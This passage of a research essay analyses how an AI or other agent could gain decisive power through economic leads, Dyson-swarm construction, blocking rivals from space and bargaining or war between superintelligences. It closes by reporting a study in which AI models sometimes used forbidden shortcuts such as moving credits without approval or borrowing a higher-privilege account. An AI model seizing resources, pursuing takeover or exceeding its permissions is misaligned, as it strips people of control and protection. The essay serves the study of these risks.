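Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Depending on the set-up, the lead eroded in 20% to 24% of them, and in 39% to 62% the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of the simulations that reached that gap, 96% included AI that accelerated its own development. In the remaining simulations, the leader was pulling away but on average had about 1.3 times the follower's income by the end.

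These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew values of a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which means he assumed in about 63% of the simulations that a gap in quality widens by itself. In the others, ac can never exceed 0.108, while βρ averages 0.25. Most simulations therefore favoured a growing lead from the start. Sytsma says the model is not a forecast and that he chose wide ranges because nobody knows the true values. The list of conditions under which a lead grows is more reliable than the percentages.

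Sytsma also simulated a strong package of measures, including limits on the leader's access to chips, that the follower adopts once the leader has five times its income. The package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-accelerating AI, but only 12% of the cases with it. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully.

Sytsma's model leaves out alliances against the leader and most trade. It also keeps the rates of copying and learning constant, although a follower may find more to copy as it falls further behind, so the gap could become large but then stop growing. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military power. The most important limitation for premise 5 is that developers in the model never lose control of their AI, so the model can show how one bloc might get far ahead, but not whether that bloc's own AI would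 then take over.

### How far ahead developers are now

The leads that outsiders can measure today are a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them. In cybersecurity, the skill most relevant to sabotage, downloadable models were six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

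These figures show roughly how long the best abilities of publicly released models stay exclusive. They don't cover models that a company has built but not released, and they don't measure the gap between the two leading companies, which could be smaller. A companion article to Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that catching up in AI quality is different from catching up economically. A country might have models almost as good as the leader's but too few chips to use them widely.

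How much advantage a lead of a few months gives also depends on the growth rate. If something doubles every d months and the follower is m months behind on the same path, the leader has 2^(m/d) times as much of it as the follower. The table applies this formula to leads of three and six months. The two figures for AI software come from estimates that Sytsma uses, and the others are Davidson's.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
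|---|---|---|---|
| World economy in recent history | 30 years | 1.006 times | 1.01 times |
| Machines and factories soon after AI matches people | 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| AI software at its recent pace | 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| AI software if AIs do the research, fast case | 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

Kokotajlo's comparison with the Industrial Revolution depends just as much on the speed of progress. If progress were ten times as fast as it was then, a six-month lead would equal five years of industrial progress, far less than the 30 he thinks would be enough. If it were 100 times as fast, the same lead would equal 50 years.

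The lead could also be large in software and small in machinery. An AI three months ahead might have software eight times as good as its nearest rival's but only 1.2 times as many machines. To get more matter and energy than its rival, it would have to use that software to build very quickly or gain control of someone else's machines.

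## The advantage of arriving first in space

An agent a few months ahead on Earth could use its lead to start an industry in space, where most of the solar system's matter and energy is still unclaimed. It would not have to fight anyone for these resources, at least at first. Premise 5 would hold if the early start let it collect enough that nobody could later oppose it.

### Taking Mercury apart

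*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly automated machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Construction begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Machines use the power to dig up rock and metal and launch it into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can dig faster.

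Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight hitting a solar collector becomes usable power. A tenth of that power lifts material off Mercury, and the rest goes to processing or is wasted. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and turning it into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, with most of its material removed in the last four.

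The feedback loop is powerful because sunlight is strong at Mercury's distance, where a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. Each square metre could supply the energy to lift about a tonne of material a year, enough for 135 square metres of new collector. Even with the five-year wait, the swarm's power would grow about 2.7-fold a year.

This calculation covers energy but mostly leaves out machinery. Diggers, launchers and factories would have to multiply as fast as the power supply, and almost none of the necessary technology exists yet. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication, and to automate any task. Some critics think a five-year wait is far too long for factories designed by a superintelligence. With a one-year wait, the whole job would take about a decade.

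Heat is a more serious problem. At the growth rate above, more than half of Mercury's mass would be lifted off in the final year, which would take about 4 × 10²² watts. If just 1% of that amount leaked into the ground as heat, the surface would reach about 3,000 kelvins, far above the melting point of iron. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvins would make the work take more than a century.

But an agent may not need a whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg allow almost four kilograms per square metre of collector, though they expect most of the surface to be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film for a complete swarm would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury. The asteroids contain several times that much material, with very little gravity and plenty of surface to radiate heat. Building a swarm within decades therefore seems possible once machines can copy themselves,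 but the figure of 31 years is not a forecast.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two parties build swarms in the same way, and one starts a year before the other. The leader always has 2.7 times as much power as the follower, whereas in Davidson's argument about superexponential growth the ratio grows. The lead matters because sunlight is limited, and the leader will have taken most of it by the time all of it is claimed.

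| Head start | Leader's power compared with follower's | Leader's final share of the sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 56% |
| 1 year | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 years | 7.3 times | 88% |
| 5 years | 140 times | 99% |

The table covers only the case where the leader leaves the follower alone, but the leader might interfere. Collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out, and a party with enough power could attack its rival's collectors. The leader would become very strong long before its swarm was complete. About seven years before finishing, it would have a thousandth of the swarm, which would supply about six billion times as much power as humanity uses now. A rival who noticed the project four years late would have to start with 53 times as many collectors as the leader did to catch up.

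Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares a grab for space resources to the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. A leader in space could come to dominate everyone else without attacking them or even making them poorer in absolute terms, so premise 5 could be true even if premise 4 were false.

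A long lead might never arise. If several parties had machines that could copy themselves, each would know what a year's delay meant and would start at once. A lead of three months, similar to those in AI today, would leave the follower with 44% of the sunlight, enough to make the leader cautious.

Going to space first might also add nothing to a lead already won on Earth. An economy could grow thousands of times larger before it needed to leave Earth, and by then one party might be dominant and could stop anyone else from launching. But nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth, so a weaker party could, by expanding into space, overtake a leader that had put everything into factories on Earth. The weaker party might disguise its project as asteroid mining for a few years, though the research and launches would be hard to hide.

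Given these doubts, I think the argument is strongest for a superintelligence that has no close rival and wants to avoid a war on Earth. It could build up its strength where nobody lives, and people might not see a reason to object until it was too late.

### Shutting rivals out of space

A leader could also lengthen its head start by keeping others on the ground. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) considers a plan in which someone sets up a self-sustaining base beyond the Earth and then fills low orbits with grit. Debris now threatens about one launch in two million. In the worst case, 6,000 tonnes of particles a millimetre across would hit each rocket ten times on average, and only one rocket in 22,000 would get through untouched. Forty flights of SpaceX's Starship could carry that much grit, at a cost of about $6 billion at roughly today's prices.

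Forethought still thinks the plan would probably fail. It might take 10 to 1,000 times as much grit as estimated, because not every particle would be the most harmful size and not every hit would destroy a rocket. Other countries would notice the launches and could bomb the launch sites. Shields would also help protect rockets, because a thin sheet of metal breaks a fast particle into a cloud of much smaller ones, which a second wall can stop. A base on the Moon could launch grit with less energy, but using the Earth's atmosphere to slow it into a low orbit would take three to six months, and most loose grit would miss the orbit.

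*Could space debris block access to outer space* leaves open that a powerful first mover might find a much better way to block access. Weapons that shoot down rockets are an obvious candidate. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* compares such a system to armed barriers across the oceans that let a few states decide which ships may pass. A superintelligence that controlled these weapons could let its own rockets through, which would be much harder if it blocked access with grit.

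### What space law would prevent

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, even by occupying or using it. It does not clearly settle who owns mined material. American law lets companies keep and sell what they extract, and the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement on space activities, also permit mining. The treaty does not forbid collecting sunlight in orbit around the Sun. A company could therefore build a large part of a Dyson swarm without clearly breaking any law.

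New rules may be slow to arrive. More than ninety countries are now active in space. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Space* (2025) warns that the existing treaties were not designed for so many, and that no international body can manage space traffic alone. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a United Nations draft resolution on keeping weapons out of space.

Forethought wants countries to agree on rules before anyone has a large lead, including a rule that missions beyond the solar system need broad international consent. If it were clearly illegal to seize space resources for exclusive use, other countries would be more likely to stop an attempt while they still could. Such a law could not restrain an agent that was already stronger than everyone else, but it might help people recognize when to act.

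### Launching probes to other galaxies

A finished Dyson swarm could supply the energy to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine launching them with giant electromagnetic guns or lasers, so that each probe carries only the fuel it needs to slow down. The part that copies itself would weigh 30 grams, an estimate based on living things, since an acorn can weigh a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a 1980 design that needs much less advanced technology.

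The table gives their results. Each time is how long the swarm would have to collect sunlight to launch all the probes, and the launch weights are for 30-gram replicators.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket for slowing down | Launch weight | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
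| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest part of their design. If the fission rocket turned half as much of its fuel into energy, its launch weight would rise about 300-fold. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so the design sends 40 probes to each galaxy to be fairly sure that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, and if there were ten times as much dust, reaching each of the most distant galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes.

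Even if all this works, the first agent to launch might not be the first to arrive. Suppose one agent sends probes at 99% of light speed, and a rival launches a year later at 99.1%. The rival's probes take the lead after about 1,000 light-years. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so the rival would reach it first, along with nearly everything beyond it. A short head start helps little unless the leader also has the fastest probes or can stop its rivals from launching. Controlling the Sun's output would make both easier.

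An agent might want to claim galaxies even if it had no use for them. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group fleeing a dominant civilisation could aim for galaxies so distant that nobody would ever catch it. To prevent this, the dominant civilisation might fill the reachable universe with police probes. It might do the same to stop aliens from gathering resources for an attack. Even an agent with a satiable goal therefore has a reason to expand, although police probes could leave most of the matter untouched.

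### Selection for the fastest colonisers

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models many groups of colonists racing one another when nobody can enforce property rights. Colonists land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch seeds towards other oases. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. If an average of one in A seeds survives the journey, a colony that launches N seeds can expect N/A of them to survive.

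Suppose a colony can launch a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, enough to found a thousand new colonies. Some colonists will leave earlier with fewer seeds, or fly farther and accept heavier losses. Their descendants pull ahead and take the empty oases before more patient colonists arrive. This continues until there is no surplus left to trade for speed. At the very front, only one seed from each oasis survives on average, however rich the oasis was.

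The same pressure makes tougher seeds extremely valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the danger per light-year raises the chance to one in a million. A million tougher seeds would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists would use enormous amounts of matter and energy to make slightly better seeds, which is why Hanson writes of burning the commons.

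In Hanson's model, the fastest colonists take over the frontier even if colonists are not greedy at the start, as long as their goals vary enough and enough generations pass. If Hanson is right, it would not help much that most agents had satiable goals. But in this model some bystanders may be spared, because colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up and may leave large quiet regions full of unused resources, with an occasional inhabited system like ours among them.

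Armstrong and Sandberg object that Hanson's colonists travel in many short hops, and selection can act at each one. If a civilisation can send probes directly to almost every galaxy, two or three generations of probes are enough to reach every star, and the original designers can keep much more control over what their descendants want.

Another reply works even if colonists make many hops. A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can expand as fast as any other and build the happy lives later. It only has to add some instructions to probes that already carry a great deal of data. If these instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. Random differences in dust and in the spacing of stars would matter far more. Computers can also check copies of their instructions against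 one another, so the goal need not drift as genes do. And because the reachable universe is finite, a tiny disadvantage in speed cannot build up forever.

This reply is convincing for values that take effect late. It does not apply to a civilisation that insists on stopping to protect each inhabited planet it passes, if each stop takes years. It also does not prevent waste along the way, because the benevolent civilisation has to burn resources for speed whenever its rivals do. It could stop burning them once so few empty oases remained that extra speed was no longer worth the resources. If both sides are about equally fast, their shares depend mostly on how much of the frontier each held at the start, which again makes events in the solar system important.

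### Meeting other civilisations

Other civilisations may already have started expanding through space. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. We see no sign of them, so civilisations that expand this way are probably rare, unless they hide well.

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models expanding civilisations like bubbles in boiling water, which appear at random places and grow until they meet. In his default scenario, they expand at half the speed of light, and one appears every billion years in each region of 100 cubic billion light-years. A very early civilisation ends up with hundreds of times the volume of one that appears today, which gets about 0.3 cubic billion light-years on average. That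 is about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, which contains our galaxy, but about one part in 8,000 of what the civilisation could have had if there were no others.

Expansion speed matters even more than the number of civilisations in this model, because a civilisation's volume grows with the cube of its speed. Civilisations that expand ten times more slowly must be a thousand times more common to claim the same total share. Olson chose the default figures for convenience and doesn't present them as the most likely ones. If civilisations appeared less often, a newcomer would have much more room.

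Arriving early is an enormous advantage, but head starts between civilizations are hundreds of millions or billions of years long, so a superintelligence would gain almost nothing against aliens by expanding a century sooner. Rivals at home and galaxies drifting out of reach are better reasons to hurry.

### Attack and defence between stars

Olson assumes that once a civilisation has settled a region, nobody can take it away. If he is wrong, arriving first is worth much less. Forethought judges that star systems seem easier to defend than to capture. If so, the first allocation of stars could last indefinitely.

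Distance gives the defender several advantages. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and learns whether an attack worked only a century after it arrives. The defender can use its whole star locally, while the attacker has to send everything across space. Even after destroying a swarm, the attacker has to land machines and hold the system against any surviving defenders to gain the star.

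Energy alone does not protect the defender, though. A one-gram projectile at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as a 130-kiloton bomb. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would contain about 4 × 10¹⁶ collectors, each one kilometre square. A star like the Sun could power one such projectile for each collector in about four days. If the projectiles were launched from ten light-years away, the defender would see the launch only about five weeks before they arrived. But the attacker would have to aim more than ten years before impact, and collectors that changed their orbits slightly at random would be almost impossible to hit.

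Defence therefore looks much easier for a mature swarm that prepares for an attack than for a probe that has just landed and has only a few grams of machinery and the nearest asteroid. If a rival's probe arrived a month later, the two would fight on nearly equal terms, and the later one might win by being better armed. A head start of a century would probably be decisive. Over a billion light-years, a probe travelling at 99.1% of light speed would arrive about a million years before one travelling at 99%, so the faster side would usually have a finished swarm in place before the slower one arrived.

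## Conflict and agreement between rivals of similar power

If two agents start expanding within a few months of each other, neither may be strong enough to take what the other holds. They then have to choose between fighting, dividing the matter and energy, and joining forces.

### The One God Hypothesis

Frohlich (2014), in *The One God Hypothesis, a Post-Singularity Scenario*, predicts that post-humans might fight until only one was left alive. He calls this hypothesis "merely speculation" and wrote the essay to challenge people who expect technology to end scarcity. He argues that every mind needs an orderly physical structure and a supply of energy, and that the laws of thermodynamics make both finite. In his view, humans need one another to have children, survive infancy and be happy, but post-humans would not, because they could rewire their brains to feel any happiness that friends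 now give them, have robots do their work, and delete any guilt about killing. Frohlich concludes that each post-human would see the others as a drain on energy that could prolong its own bliss, and would do best by getting rid of them.

The premise about scarcity is true, but Frohlich's conclusion does not follow if war uses up resources and its outcome is uncertain. Suppose ten equally strong post-humans have 10 units of energy each, and a war to the last survivor would burn 20 of the 100 units. Each would have a 10% chance of winning the remaining 80, an average of 8, so each would do better to keep its 10. The premise that post-humans would need nothing from one another is false, because each needs the others not to attack it.

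The argument does work for a post-human who could kill all the others at little risk, as an agent with a decisive strategic advantage might. Frohlich is also right to worry about a world where nobody enforces the peace. All ten might prefer to keep their 10 units and still go to war because each feared that another was about to strike.

### The bargaining theory of war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational states ever fight, since they could agree on a settlement in advance and avoid the losses of war. Suppose two rivals want the same asteroids, which are worth 100 to each. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the stronger side and 30 − 10 = 20 to the weaker one. Both sides would be better off with any split that gives the stronger side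 between 60 and 80.

In general, if the whole prize is worth 1, the stronger side wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂, both prefer any peaceful share x for the stronger side that satisfies

p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

The range of deals that both rivals would prefer to fighting is as wide as the losses that fighting would inflict on each of them, added together. Fearon measures these losses relative to the value of the prize, so the range would be narrow if the prize were a galaxy and each side stood to lose only a few factories.

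Diminishing returns widen the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If each side's utility is the square root of what it gets, the stronger side's 70% chance of winning 100 is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 49, and the weaker side's 30% chance is worth as much as a guaranteed 9. Any split that gave the stronger side between 49 and 91 would then be better for both sides than war, even if war wasted no resources.

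The table shows how the range changes with what the two sides believe and who strikes first. Each side loses 10 from war in every row, and utility is again proportional to the amount each side gets.

| Situation | Least the stronger side accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Stronger side's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put the stronger side's chance at 70% | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
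| The weaker side thinks its own chance is 60% | 60 | 50 | No deal possible |
| The stronger side wins 85% of the time if it attacks first, 55% if its rival does | 75 | 35 | No deal possible |
| The stronger side wins 60% of the time if it attacks first, 80% if its rival does | 50 | 10 | 50 to 90 |
| The stronger side's chance has risen to 90% | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |

### Hidden strength and indivisible prizes

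In the second row, the two sides disagree about who would win. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about its enemy, but explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. An AI that had found a way into its rival's computers would face the same problem, because the rival would fix the weakness as soon as it learned of it.

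Uncertainty about costs can also lead to war. Suppose the stronger side doesn't know whether war would cost its rival 10 or 25. The rival would give up as much as 80 in the first case and 95 in the second. If the stronger side demands 80, the rival will accept in either case. If it demands 95, it gets either 95 or a war worth 60 to it, which is better on average than 80 if it thinks the higher cost is more than 57% likely. The rival would claim the lower cost whichever was true, so the stronger side learns nothing from the claim.

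Some prizes are hard to divide. If anything less than all 100 units is worthless to the stronger side, no split will satisfy it. The two sides could still draw lots, with a 70% chance for the stronger side. Each would then have the same chance of winning as in a war, but without the damage. According to Fearon, Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But if the stronger side lost the draw, it could still go to war with a 70% chance of winning. This fits Powell's (2006) argument that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, in which one or both sides cannot be trusted to keep a bargain.

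### Promises that cannot bind

Fearon compares states that would gain a lot by attacking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often punish a cheat later, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't. In the table's third row, peace fails because whoever strikes first gains too much. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone often causes wars, since European states had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. Agreement becomes easier when defenders have the advantage, as in the fourth row. That may be the usual situation between distant stars.

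A predictable change in strength is more dangerous. Suppose both sides know that the stronger one will finish a better AI next year, raising its chance of winning a war from 70% to 90%. War is worth 20 to the weaker side now but will be worth 0 then. The stronger side can promise to leave it 25 forever, but next year nothing will make it keep that promise. Even if the two sides then shared the savings from peace equally, the weaker side would get only 10. Because war now is worth more to it than that, the weaker side may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked later.

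The stronger side could try to pay in advance by letting its rival use the whole prize until the new AI is ready. If that year accounts for 5% of everything the prize will ever be worth, the payment is worth only 5, and the weaker side still does better by attacking. In Fearon's model, where the rising side later takes as much as it can without causing a war, the weaker side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

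Here p₁ and p₂ are the stronger side's chances of winning before and after the change, and δ is the weight each year gets compared with the year before. The weaker side's cost of war, c, is measured in years of income from the whole prize. In the example, δ is 0.95 and c is 2, so the left side is 0.155 and the right side is 0.005. Payment in advance would work even less well if the prize were the Sun's output for billions of years, because one year's output would be a tiny fraction of the total.

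The rising side can avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or sharing its source. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make similar gains, a practice known as compensation. An AI developer could share its new model or some of its chips if it trusted its rival not to seek more.

Matter and energy are also hard to bargain over, because whoever gets more of them becomes better able to fight for the rest. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon argues that this problem arises only when the smallest possible transfer greatly changes the odds of winning. Two rivals could keep their strength balanced by handing over solar collectors a few at a time, but they would have to keep adjusting, because a swarm of collectors that can multiply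 its power 2.7-fold a year soon turns a small advantage into a large one.

*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The objection is fair, and it means that the theory can identify circumstances in which superintelligences might fight but can't predict how often they would.

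### Whether superintelligences could bargain better than states

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi expects technology to make bargaining more rational. He suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided the First World War if they had realised that the fighting would not stay limited. Fearon suspects that poor reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than secret information does. He knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because an opponent stood firm in a crisis. If Fearon is right, superintelligences could avoid many wars just by forecasting better.

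Rivals would still have reasons to keep secrets. An AI that showed a rival its code to prove it was honest might also show the rival how to defeat it, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have seen it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that more capable AI may not prevent bargaining failures by default, because these come from incentives rather than a lack of ability. Assadi suggests that rivals might someday reveal only what they need for a bargain by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

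In theory, rivals that can read each other's code could make binding promises. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects. Both programs would then cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different one, because the other program would defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these early constructions brittle because they depend on an exact match. A single extra space in one program could end the cooperation. Later designs relax this requirement but can still lead to unstable outcomes, even when every program is fully visible.

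Modern AI systems are also very hard to interpret. According to *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, asking AIs to trust each other's code is like asking people to trust each other's brain scans. Assadi has the same doubt about scaled-up versions of today's systems, but adds that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to interpret, since being trusted is useful. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it had adopted that goal. If the post-humans in Frohlich's story can delete guilt, they can presumably also make themselves unable to break a treaty.

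Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposes a way for two AIs to cooperate without verifying each other's code. They could jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer everything they own to it. They would have to check the successor only while they built it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton in this way.

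The weighted average needs care. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants digits of pi, and a unit of matter makes one of either. A successor that scored each paperclip at 0.7 and each digit at 0.3 would make only paperclips. If it instead maximised

0.7 log(paperclips) + 0.3 log(digits)

it would use 70% of the matter for paperclips and 30% for digits. The two AIs would therefore have to agree on a formula as well as on weights.

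They would also have to trust the builders. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but contained a hidden trick. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons that it still had. Superintelligent rivals would be better at finding such tricks, but also at hiding them. Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

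Being able to make binding commitments can itself cause a war. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists incompatible aggressive commitments and different ideas of fairness among the reasons intelligent agents fail to cooperate. In the asteroid example, the stronger side might bind itself to accept no less than 78, while the weaker side binds itself to accept no less than 38. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than a war would, but together they add up to 116. If each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, they will have to fight.

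Superintelligences would probably be better than states at avoiding wars that start from simple mistakes. It is much less clear that they could cope with sudden changes in strength, which might be more common among agents that can quickly improve themselves. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year has little reason to merge now on terms based on its current strength, and its rival has a reason to attack before it grows stronger.

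An agent may not know whether it has a rival, and Bostrom admits that this uncertainty complicates his thesis. An agent that suspects a hidden rival might expand quickly to get ahead of it, or stay small to avoid provoking it. It might also suspect that it is in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and act however it thinks its observer would reward. These possibilities make it harder to infer that an agent will try to seize resources just because they would be useful to it.

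### States racing to build the first superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A state falling behind would have a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The winner might lose control of a machine stronger than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the machine could overthrow their own government.

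Secrecy does not solve the problem. If spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little, but if they cannot, the rival has more reason to attack. By Fearon's model, the rival's choice would then depend mostly on how much it would lose by attacking. Suppose it has an even chance of winning a war over a prize of 100 but would lose 60 in a nuclear exchange. War is worth −10 to it, which is worse than giving up the whole prize. A cyberattack with losses of only 5 and a 20% chance of stopping the project would be worth trying if success saved the rival even half of the prize. Katzke and Futerman accordingly worry about limited attacks that a state thinks it can keep from escalating.

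They call the choice between racing and holding back a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. The table gives their illustrative figures for the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. Inspections could therefore prevent a race even if they were far from perfect. Fearon likewise thinks two such states should be able to reach the better outcome by talking, if trust is the only problem.

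But the result depends heavily on the figure for racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did. Leaders who expect to win and to keep control may well value racing that highly. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States would race because it thinks building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of disaster, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds one, which it considers just as bad. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds one to below 10%.

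Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can detect. They think inspectors could distinguish such a project from civilian work without learning many military secrets. This seems optimistic, since companies already use very large data centres for commercial models, and satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less hardware. Their argument is strongest as a warning to leaders who think winning the race would make them safe.

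### What happens to weaker third parties

An agreement between strong agents only has to satisfy those who could wreck it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. The European powers avoided fighting one another over much of the continent, but this made the people who lived there no safer.

Suppose people hold 5 units of resources that two rival AIs both want. While the AIs are evenly matched, each may want people as allies, or at least not want them to help the other side. An AI that took the 5 units might then lose support and defences worth 6 units, so people would be safe. Once the AIs have settled their dispute, they might lose only 2 units by taking the same resources. An agreement that prevented a terrible war could therefore also remove people's protection.

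Hanson hoped that people in a world of much more capable robots could rely on the law. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes his comparison of these people to someone choosing a country to retire to. They would have few skills to offer, but could live comfortably on their property if the robots used the same laws with people as with one another. The essay replies that AIs able to merge their goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. It adds that an AI that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that does not, so safer AIs could lose out to those that are free to join forces.

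This reply depends on AIs being able to merge easily. If they cannot verify each other's goals, they may need property rights and courts for a long time, and breaking the rules that protect people might make other AIs doubt the rules that protect them. But AIs could write laws that cover only themselves, just as human property laws do not protect animals' property. Shared laws would help people most if AIs found it hard to exclude people without weakening the system for everyone.

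People would be more likely to survive if one of the strong agents cared about them. Suppose an AI with 30% of all resources would give up a millionth of its share to keep people alive. That is 300 times the billionth of all resources that Greenblatt thinks would probably be more than enough, so the AI could keep them alive with its own resources or make their survival a condition of merging. One sympathetic agent might therefore be enough, if it was strong enough to influence the settlement. But its rivals could also threaten people to win concessions from it, and an AI that had no use for people might offer to spare them only in return for a larger share.

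## What tests on present AI systems show

Whether premise 3 holds depends largely on the goals that training produces, and researchers can at least test existing systems for them. A test has to distinguish seeking resources from using what a task needs. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated AI communities, uses short-term survival as the criterion. It classifies an agent's attack on a neighbour as self-preservation if the agent is trying to avoid starving, and as power-seeking if it already has plenty. For an agent doing office work, the equivalent criterion is what the job requires.

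The strength of the evidence also depends on whether someone requested the behaviour in the prompt, training rewarded it, or it appeared without either. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about what agents do without being asked, so prompted cases are weak evidence for it.

### Forbidden shortcuts in office tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can get a job onto the processors sooner by using a higher-privilege account that isn't its own. The prompt never mentions the shortcut. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, and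 the models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

The table gives the results for six of the conditions, with 210 runs in each.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| The same, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

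When the shortcut was allowed, models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. This is good evidence that usefulness affects what they do. But all ten models had the same incentives, and their behavior still differed. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. Usefulness alone therefore does not determine whether a model pursues something.

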